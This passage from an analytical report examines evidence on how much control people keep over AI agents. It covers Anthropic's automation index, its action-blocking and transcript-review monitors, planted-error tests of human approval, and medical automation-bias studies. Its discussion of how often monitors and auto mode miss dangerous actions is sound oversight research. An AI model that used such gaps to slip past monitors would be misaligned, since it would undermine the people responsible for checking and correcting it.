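Most of these results depend on one Claude model correctly judging what another did. In *Who's in Charge?*, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, and even a small error rate matters when severe cases are rare. If the model wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%.

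Shao and colleagues checked each of their questions on ten public conversations. The model's answers matched human labels 56% of the time at first, and the researchers rewrote the instructions until they matched every time. The perfect score is weak evidence of accuracy on new conversations because the instructions were tuned to those same ten. Even ten correct answers on new conversations would have been compatible with an error rate of up to about 26%. The public conversations were also more casual than typical use of Claude. In an account of the project, Anthropic acknowledges that some questions that worked well on the public conversations produced misleading categories on real Claude data, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations.

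Anthropic checked some of the coding study's labels against automatic records. In more than 90% of the sessions that its model labelled as creating or changing code, the records showed changes to code. There is no such record of who made a decision, and Anthropic adds that the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable standard. The large gap between 70% of planning and 20% of execution would probably remain even with a fair amount of labelling error, but a change of a few points from year to year might reflect only that error.

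Anthropic also profits from what it is measuring. It published the 97% approval rate in an article explaining why it was replacing manual approval with its own product. The rate comes from a simple count of clicks, so I would be suspicious of how the company chose which counts to publish rather than of the number itself. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford, told Guo in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* that "there is no independent source to corroborate" what AI companies report about usage. She co-leads the AI Observatory, a public platform that collects and analyses real conversations to help fill that gap.

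The Stanford study partly addressed this problem. It was one of three in a pilot programme in which outside groups chose their own questions. Anthropic could review the work only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, so the researchers were free to publish inconvenient results. But Anthropic still ran the analysis, removed or altered under 5% of the data, and gave the researchers only totals.

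There is less evidence from other companies about who decides. Anthropic cites a study of usage data from the AI search company Perplexity, which found that people mostly used its agent for productivity and learning, but this describes what people delegate rather than how closely they watch. Anthropic also cites a survey that found agents in regular use tended to be simple and supervised by people, though it relies on practitioners' own accounts. Approval and interruption rates from OpenAI, Microsoft or Google, counted in the same way, would show whether Claude's users are typical.

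Organisations that use agents could also study their own logs. For Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a software analytics company combined records of Claude Code sessions with data from GitHub, where programmers store and review code, to compare how closely people supervised an agent with what their teams produced. A bank or a ministry could go further, because it knows what happened after the session ended. The housing department could check who wrote the rule for blank incomes, whether anyone read it before the flats were allocated, and how many applicants would have ranked differently without it.

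## What AI companies report about their own research

AI companies use their own agents to build new AI systems, and they can see the agents' logs and what happened to the work. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures from these records. These figures are the most direct measurements so far of how much of an organisation's work has passed to AI.

AI research and development (R&D) also deserves separate attention because it shapes every later system. A bad choice in training a general-purpose model can affect every bank, ministry and hospital that uses it, whereas one in a bank's lending software affects that bank's customers. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, add that the company may never detect the resulting flaws, and that fixing them is costly because it requires retraining the model.

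The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says that this has not happened and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. People could lose influence well before then. If research needs far fewer people, a handful of executives and engineers could decide which dangerous capabilities to develop, with few colleagues able to object.

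### The oversight gap

That last concern comes from *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which sets out what a company would need to track. The paper defines oversight of AI research as the extent to which people understand the process and use that understanding to control it, for example by checking an AI system's output for errors. The oversight gap is the oversight the research needs minus the oversight people achieve.

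Chan and colleagues distinguish the oversight a company achieves from its oversight capacity, the expertise, staff time and monitoring tools it could use. A company may leave capacity unused to save money or through negligence. Suppose, using hours of review as a rough unit, that a team's work needs 100 hours a week, and the team has 80 hours of qualified staff time but uses only 50. The gap between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved is 50 hours, and hiring more reviewers won't narrow it while 30 available hours go unused. If agents then triple the team's output and better tools double its capacity, the team needs 300 hours and could manage 160. If it still uses only 50, the gap grows to 250 hours, even though an audit of its tools and staffing would show that capacity had doubled.

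Nobody knows how many hours of oversight are enough, and people disagree about how to trade oversight against speed and cost. Chan and colleagues therefore look at changes in the need for oversight rather than its absolute level.

Automation could move the gap in either direction. Agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. Agents might also make fewer mistakes than people, or free researchers from routine work to do more checking. But agents also produce more code and experiments for people to check, and some of the results may be harder to understand. Researchers who no longer do the work themselves may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. Faster progress could also make each decision matter more, because the next model would be a bigger step from the last.

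The paper proposes 14 metrics. Three of those that bear on oversight are fairly easy for a company to start with: how much it uses AI in high-stakes decisions, how its researchers divide their time, and what it permits its AI systems to do. Tracking high-stakes decisions avoids much of the trouble with counting every decision equally, though someone still has to say which decisions are high-stakes. Permission lists show what the company has authorized its AI systems to do, and time records could show whether people who have the right to check AI's work spend any time doing so.

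A fourth metric, the retrospective, takes the most effort but comes closest to testing whether oversight works. A company examines defects it has found in its research, how much people and machines had reviewed the work, and how long each defect went unnoticed. Chan and colleagues would be especially concerned if defects and AI's role in high-stakes decisions rose together. Bodkin and colleagues object that such metrics lag behind the problem and don't indicate what value would be too high. A retrospective also can't include defects that nobody has found.

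In a small published result, Anthropic estimated that having Claude automatically review every change to the company's code would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Claude.ai before they reached users. Those bugs had passed whatever review existed at the time, so the result supports the hope that AI can add to oversight capacity. It doesn't show how many bugs Claude would miss in code that has not yet failed.

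### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, reports how much of the company's AI R&D is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic measured AI's share of the R&D using a scale from the research group Epoch AI.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) takes its name from O*NET, a database that describes the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs. Its descriptions are too vague to track AI research. For example, one task it lists for computer scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could cover nearly anything they do. Epoch AI instead listed over sixty specific tasks, such as watching a training run for faults, and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current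 AI automates it. Anthropic calls the levels AL0 to AL5.

| Level | AI's part | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Adds nothing | Does the work |
| AL1, marginal | Helps occasionally with lookups, ideas or polishing | Works much as before |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives the work and reviews everything |
| AL3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Makes the decisions and puts the pieces together |
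| AL4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects course and approves the output |
| AL5, autonomous | Does the task from start to finish | Has little or no involvement |

Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 groups, 378 of which were the most detailed categories. Claude then investigated how people at the company carried out these tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

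In August 2026 Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. By subtraction, between 64% and 74% was at AL3, where people still make the decisions, and less than 10% was at lower levels, where AI assists at most.

The share of Anthropic's work at AL4 or above rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, much faster than AI use in the business surveys, which rose by about 7 percentage points in eleven months. But the share above a fixed threshold can jump even when the underlying change is modest. If much of Anthropic's work was already just below AL4 in February, a somewhat better model could have caused the whole increase. Reporting the share at every level for each month would show whether that happened.

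### What it takes to supervise

The step from AL3 to AL4 matters most for control. At AL3 a person makes the decisions along the way, while at AL4 she sets the goal and afterwards approves or redirects what the AI has done, much like the approver on Feng and colleagues' scale. She keeps formal authority over the result, but her real authority depends on how well she can judge it.

Bodkin and colleagues point out that the definition of "leads" does not require the supervisor to understand the work. An engineer could ask Claude to speed up a training program, see that the new version is faster and passes its tests, and approve it without knowing what changed. She would have supervised the task in Epoch AI's sense but had little oversight in Chan and colleagues' sense, because she couldn't have noticed a fault that the tests missed. Her task would count as AL4, and so would that of an engineer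 who made the same request but read the new program closely and rejected part of it.

One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". The company chose this remark for an article, and neither the remark nor a percentage at AL4 shows how common the experience is.

How often people correct an AI may indicate how much control they have kept. Anthropic reports that the rate at which its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude during a task fell steadily over a year. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. These two measures overlap, because a Claude model counted a session as successful only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. The results could mean that Claude's work improved, but they could also mean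 that engineers stopped checking it closely.

OpenAI publishes similar figures on how often people have to intervene in tasks of different lengths. Bodkin and colleagues consider the intervention rate the closest available proxy for staff understanding, though it can't distinguish an engineer who understands the code from one who asks the AI again whenever the code fails. To measure understanding directly, they propose comprehension audits, in which staff explain their work to independent auditors.

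### Fifty cases a week

Anthropic's second set of figures covers its monitoring of agents, including an automated system that checks what an agent is about to do and can block or change actions that look dangerous. IT之家 reports that Anthropic examined more than a billion agent decisions made in August 2026 and found that this system had blocked about one in 47,000. That is roughly 21,000 blocked actions in the month.

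Another system reviews what agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000, go to a person. At ten minutes each, one employee could read those 50 in a little over a working day, but reading all 100,000 would take more than 400 full-time employees.

At Anthropic, 50 pieces of agents' work a week reach a person through central monitoring. People look at more than these, because engineers also supervise their own agents and approve the results. Central monitoring matters most when the engineer in charge has missed something or when nobody is watching the agent.

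The low rate of blocked actions has the same weakness as a low override rate. If only one decision in 47,000 was dangerous, the system may have caught them all. If one in 10,000 was dangerous, there were about 100,000 such decisions in August, and the system missed at least 79,000 of them, or more if some of the blocked actions were harmless. Testing the system with planted dangerous actions would show how many it misses.

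Because the software ranks the transcripts, it controls the agenda of its human reviewers, who decide what to do about the 50 cases they receive but don't choose which 50. As with the city committee's shortlist, reading a random sample of the remaining transcripts would show whether the ranking was leaving out anything important. Even 50 randomly chosen transcripts a week would add up to 2,600 in a year.

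### OpenAI and Google use different measures

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. The term means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called at the same time for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

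OpenAI also reported that agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. If the two kinds of workday were equivalent, agents would be doing about 76% of the work. This is compatible with Anthropic's much lower figure of 26%, because OpenAI's ratio covers everything people hand to agents, including chunks of work under close direction, which would count as AL3 at Anthropic. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the ratio shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace, and that people still decide what needs doing.

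The forecasting company FutureSearch reports that Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes the model, lists the capability thresholds for both automating and accelerating machine-learning research as "not reached". This assessment covers what the model can do, so it doesn't show how much research Google's staff already delegate to AI. A company could delegate a great deal to a model that falls well short of the threshold.

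Anthropic reports a share of tasks, OpenAI reports a ratio of workdays, and Google reports an assessment of capability. Because these measures differ, no one can use them to rank the three companies by how much control they have handed over to AI.

### Who wrote the code

All three companies publish the share of their new code that AI writes. Bodkin and colleagues report that by October 2026 each company put its share at 75% or more. Chan and colleagues, writing in March, gave 50% for Google. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, up from the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025.

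The reported share of code written by AI depends on what counts as code. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's figure rises from 80% to over 90% if it includes scripts and experimental code as well as production code. That difference could easily be larger than the real change in a company's use of AI over several months.

A more serious problem is that AI changes how much code there is. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Suppose an engineer who used to merge 100 lines a day, all written by her, now merges 800. If Claude writes 80% of them, she writes 160 lines, 60% more than before, even though her share has fallen to 20%. If Claude writes 90%, she writes 80 lines, 20 fewer than before.

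The extra code may also be less valuable. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. Anthropic says that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In March 2026 it polled 130 of its research staff, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), in a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, criticised similar survey evidence for its small sample, the framing of its questions and respondents' poor calibration.

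Even a perfect measure of who writes the code would be a poor measure of who has control. An engineer who specifies exactly what a program must do, has Claude write it, and reads every line before merging it keeps most of the control, even though she has written 0% of the code. Conversely, if her colleague types out a design that Claude recommended and that he doesn't understand, he has written 100% of the code but made few of the decisions. The share of code that Claude writes also wouldn't change if Anthropic stopped having people review code.

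The amount of code still matters for oversight, because people have to read code to understand it. An engineer who carefully reviews 100 lines an hour would need a full eight-hour working day to review 800. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with what Claude writes. The company could then slow down, rely more on automated review, or accept that people understand less of its code. Claude could be writing 80% of the code in any of these cases.

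### Testing the index

Anthropic's index is a better measure than the share of code written by AI because it covers the whole research process and includes what the person did. But Claude did most of the assessment, and "large chunks" of a task are hard to distinguish from "most of the task". Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective".

Small errors at the boundary between AL3 and AL4 would matter. If 90% of the work is at AL3 or above, and the grading model rated one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4 but made no other mistakes, a reported 26% at AL4 would mean a true figure of about 19%. The February result limits how common this error could be. If the same model graded both months with the same instructions, and at least a fifth of the work was already at AL3 in February, an error rate of one in ten would have put at least about 2% of the work at AL4 that month. Anthropic reported less than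 1%. The steep rise is therefore more trustworthy than the exact percentage, unless the grader made more mistakes on the later records.

However, Epoch AI published the scale in June, and the listed tasks came from July, so anyone grading February's work would presumably have had to reconstruct how people did it. An engineer who discussed a decision aloud would have left less evidence than an agent that logged every step. The July sample could have a similar bias because it also relies on written records.

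The index also depends on how much each task counts. If the 378 detailed categories had equal weight, 98 of them at AL4 would produce the reported 26%. Giving Claude the lead on one more would raise the index by about a quarter of a percentage point, whether that category was tidying charts or choosing which model to train next. Weighting by hours would give too little weight to choosing which model to train, which may take a few people an afternoon. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the danger in moving from AI that collaborates to AI that leads is that it would make more consequential decisions, such as which direction research takes. Chan and colleagues' metric for high-stakes decisions would capture this better than an average over all tasks.

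Anthropic's experiments show how much can depend on the few decisions left to people. In one project, its agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible performance. The agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined running time, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which set the agents' goal. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had to look beyond the score to find this out.

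Claude may be getting better at this kind of judgment too. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had started in an unhelpful direction and asked various models what they would have done next. A Claude model that could see how each session ended rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had gone wrong, the result doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than they do. It does suggest that people may not keep the more consequential decisions simply because AI is bad at making them.

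The most basic difficulty in measuring the fraction of a company's work that AI does is that having AI changes what work the company does. A comment on Redwood Research's blog calls the fraction a relatively useless measure for this reason. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of software errors. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years, so without Claude it probably wouldn't have happened.

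Suppose a company has 100 research tasks, all led by people. It then adds 35 tasks that nobody would have done without AI, and lets AI lead them. AI's share rises from zero to 26%, although people still lead every task they led before. The index can also understate a transfer. If AI instead takes over 20 of the original 100 tasks, and people spend the time they save on 20 new tasks checking AI's work, AI leads 20 of 120 tasks, or about 17%, even though it has taken over 20% of the tasks people used to lead.

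Tracking a fixed list of tasks would separate these cases, but the list would go out of date. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo of key findings, which AI systems might not need to do if they can share results another way. A company could report both who now leads the tasks that existed in February and who leads everything it does today.

### What outsiders could check

AI companies also have an interest in how people interpret these numbers. A high figure makes Claude look valuable to customers and supports Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call to slow AI development, while a low one might reassure regulators. Outside checks are therefore important, and Anthropic has allowed some.

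METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's main estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with about 80% of the acceleration tentatively attributed to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

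How fast models improve affects how much oversight a company needs, though it doesn't measure control. If models improve twice as fast and people do the same amount of checking each month, each improvement gets half as much checking. METR's finding suggests that Anthropic needs considerably more oversight than it did a year ago, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic's oversight has kept up.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR disclosed the important redactions, but readers still can't reproduce much of the reasoning behind its conclusions.

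Even people with good access can disagree about whether a company has crossed its own threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" a related threshold, for dramatic acceleration. That threshold requires progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's public report as showing that Anthropic had already met the acceleration threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.

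That threshold concerns the pace of progress. Bodkin and colleagues found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had said what level of automation or human intervention would make it stop or slow down. Pachocki's November 2026 proposal comes closer to setting such a level. AI companies would set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI to an agreed standard. In Chan and colleagues' terms, the need for oversight could then grow only after the capacity for it had grown. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss also doesn't show whether people or AI did the research, and greater capacity for oversight would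 help only if companies used it.

Anthropic suggests that computing power may be the easiest of its three measurements for outsiders to verify, but it is the least informative about control. The company reported how it divided its computing power between AI R&D and safety research for one week in July, and cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a large model. A small share for safety therefore doesn't show how much work people put into it.

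Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have, and to have them monitor metrics like these. The evaluators could grade a random sample of the 15,000 tasks by hand and compare their levels with those Claude assigned. For tasks that Claude led, they could ask whoever approved the result what that person checked and what would have led them to reject it.

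## Tests of whether people can check and overrule AI

Users of Claude Code refuse about 3% of the actions it asks permission to take. They might be reading carefully and catching every bad action, or barely reading the requests and refusing about 3% at random. A larger sample wouldn't show which is true, because nobody knows which actions were bad.

An investigator can test whether people check an AI system's requests by planting errors. Suppose she mixes 100 requests she knows are dangerous into several thousand harmless ones, and finds that careful users refuse all 100 while careless users refuse about three. She also needs to count refusals of harmless requests, because a person who refused everything would catch every planted error without reading any of them. People have real authority over a system's actions only if their answers depend on what it proposes. The difference between their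 refusal rates for dangerous and harmless requests measures how much their answers do.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic published a test of this kind in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

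Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command they were shown. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat.

With over a thousand testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points. The decline during a session is less certain, because Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomly assigned testers to see the dangerous command early or late. If it didn't, the testers who got through 50 requests might have been clicking quickly from the start. Fatigue is the more natural explanation, but either is a problem for any procedure in which one person approves hundreds of requests a day.

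Anthropic also reports how often the testers and auto mode disagreed, which is enough to reconstruct the full result.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught six (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed. They would have caught about 16 if human and machine mistakes had been unrelated. Requiring approval from both auto mode and a tester would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, so people added almost nothing to the automated check in this experiment.

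The artificial setting could have skewed the result in either direction. The testers had no project of their own to lose, so they had less reason to read carefully. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the same weakness in earlier research. Of the 13 experiments it collected that tested for automation bias, nine found it. In five of those nine, the participants were paid online workers judging matters in which they had no stake or expertise, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did a task from their own jobs. On the other hand, Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. They also encountered a dangerous command once per session, probably far more often than an ordinary user does.

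Anthropic chose the dangerous commands, and they were the sort that auto mode is designed to block. People might do better at catching errors that require knowledge of the work, such as the one in the program that counted housing applicants' blank incomes as zero. The company also has a commercial interest in the result, and it doesn't report how many harmless requests the testers or auto mode refused in the experiment. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that constant requests for approval don't make people behave safely. But he points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the company's wider safety claims. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test that used deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that auto mode missed considerably more than Anthropic had reported.

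The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a bank officer or a civil servant would catch a mistake. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that it would probably remain even after a large correction for routine approvals of this kind.

### When the better checker is an AI

A person who approves nearly every dangerous command has formal authority over an agent's actions but little real authority, so removing her approval step takes away less control than it seems to. The control that remains belongs to whoever decides what the automated check will block. In auto mode, for instance, the check should never approve certain actions, even if the user asks. To carry out one of them, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Organisations can add their own rules about what the check should never approve. A company that writes and tests such rules could have more control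 over its agents than it had when its engineers were approving nearly every request.

An automated checker is also easier to test than a person. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, planted harmful actions in records of real coding sessions to see which ones Anthropic's auto mode would miss. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode, Apollo tested it again, partly on cases Anthropic had never seen, and the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Improving and retesting a thousand human reviewers, who would still get tired, would take much longer.

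People can control a checker that outperforms them on individual cases, much as a bank's risk committee can control a lending model that predicts defaults better than any committee member. To do so, they need to choose the test cases, understand the results and be able to replace the checker. If the vendor does all of this, its clients have only the vendor's word that the checker works. When one company trains both the agent and its checker, the two may also share blind spots. Planted errors would reveal such a blind spot only if somebody had thought to plant that kind of error.

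Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, although its own experiment seems to weigh against this. The advice makes sense if requests to approve such changes are rare and the reviewer knows the system well. Users frequently reject Claude's plans, which suggests that they do read some requests.

### Human review in public decisions

Governments often answer concerns about automated decisions by requiring an official to review them. Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people generally can't do the checking these policies call for, and that the policies therefore make flawed systems look legitimate. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a paper on delegation to AI agents, says that in Green's view human oversight is a rubber stamp in practice. For one cause, it cites Lisanne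 Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation leaves people with monitoring, the role they are worst at.

Later evidence from public decisions is more mixed. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews research on judges who receive a computer-generated score of a defendant's risk. The first randomised trial in a working court, with 1,891 cases, found no effect on the main outcomes. The review concludes that the scores' influence is very modest at most. This should reassure people who fear that judges simply obey the scores, but it also means the scores weren't helping much. The average effect could be zero even if some judges follow the score and others react against it. The review calls for longer studies of whether overrides change over time.

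People can also err by ignoring good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public on an identification task. Participants gave an answer, saw a recommendation and could then change their answer. The rate of automation bias, switching to a wrong recommendation, was 9.0% among the public and 3.9% among the cadets. The rate of algorithm aversion, reluctance to accept a machine's advice, was about 45% in both groups, so only warning these participants against trusting AI too much would have addressed the less common error.

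Neither result shows that the officer who spends 20 seconds on each military target can check the AI effectively. A judge usually hears arguments from both sides and gives reasons, and participants in the West Point experiment had to commit to an answer before they saw the machine's. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* cites earlier research showing that requiring people to answer first reduces overreliance, but that people prefer and trust designs without this requirement. An agency that chose software based on staff preferences might therefore choose a design that weakens their judgment.

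### Wrong advice in medicine

Medical researchers have planted errors more systematically. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

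A randomised trial in Pakistan tested whether wrong AI advice misleads physicians who have been trained to question it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in how to use and question AI, diagnosed six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points on those cases. Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The effect on those who read the wrong advice was therefore probably larger.

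The EU's AI Act expects the people who oversee high-risk systems to be aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) examines this provision. The trial is relevant to it because the physicians had learned to evaluate AI output critically, and wrong advice still lowered their scores.

Both experiments compared good advice with bad advice, and neither tested physicians working alone, so some of the drop may come from losing helpful suggestions rather than from following harmful ones. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions alone, look at an AI system's answer and its cited sources, and then answer again. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

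In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. The physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of these and gave it up in 17. They kept it in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought none of the cited sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These groups are small, and because the physicians themselves judged the sources, the result doesn't prove that citations caused the mistakes. It is still troubling for efforts to make AI easier to audit, since citations are supposed to help people check answers.

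Published rates of automation bias vary widely, partly because researchers divide by different totals. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated from tissue images whether the share of tumour cells was above or below a threshold. They abandoned a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. In a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), wrong advice caused harm, strictly defined, in only 12 observations.

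| Study | Correct answers lost to wrong advice | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | 35% | Decisions where the physician was right and the AI wrong |
| Chanda and colleagues, same 17 decisions | 2% | All decisions |
| *Stuck on Suggestions* | 7% | All assessments made with AI |
| Lung pathology trial | 0.2% | All observations |

In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, the person was right and the AI wrong in 6.5% of decisions, and the person gave way in 35% of those cases. Wrong advice therefore changed about 2% of all decisions from right to wrong. A hospital needs that overall share to know whether AI is harming its patients. Measuring control requires the 35%, because a better model could push the overall share towards zero even if people gave way just as often, or more often, when they were right and the AI was wrong.

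Ordinary practice may be less worrying than these tests suggest. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, researchers could not reliably tell which clinical notes came from physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment. This is good evidence that the physicians weren't copying the assessments. But the researchers didn't plant errors, so the trial doesn't show whether the physicians would have caught one.

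Organisations can influence how often people defer to AI. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels and corrected fewer wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. A credit officer who must justify every departure from a system's recommendation in writing faces the same kind of extra effort. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training overseers on cases with known errors and making sure that overriding a system doesn't damage anyone's career.

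### Whether people understand what they approve

Reviewers can reject a bad change only if they can recognise it, and using AI may affect whether they learn to do so. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, reports average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the group without AI. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill a supervisor of AI most needs. The AI group did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

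Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants who only had it write code averaged 39%, while two who had it write code and then asked it questions about the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the more curious ones might have scored well anyway. The contrast is still a reason for caution with usage data, because a count of who wrote the code would not distinguish the two groups.

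*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found a similar trade-off. Students who used AI scored 89% on a coding assessment, while those who didn't scored 69%. Immediately afterwards, only 48% of the AI group could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 85% of the others. Recall is a rough test of understanding, but a student who can't remember any of her program would probably struggle to defend it.

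Reviewers could ask AI to explain unfamiliar code, but *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI assistance didn't improve people's understanding of code. People with AI scored 3.22 out of 4, compared with 3.23 for people without it. Those with AI also took 11% longer to react on a secondary task, a sign of greater mental effort, though they didn't report working harder. Most participants understood the code well with or without AI, so AI might help more with harder programs.

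None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether professionals lose skills they already have. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that the answer might come late because existing data mostly show people using skills they learned earlier, and show much less about whether the next generation is learning them. A company could appear to supervise AI well for years because its senior staff learned the work before AI arrived.

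### Review records and comprehension audits

Programmers traditionally come to understand one another's code by reviewing it. Bodkin and colleagues studied this practice in the public projects of 224 organisations that develop AI, counting pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from early 2024 to mid-2026.

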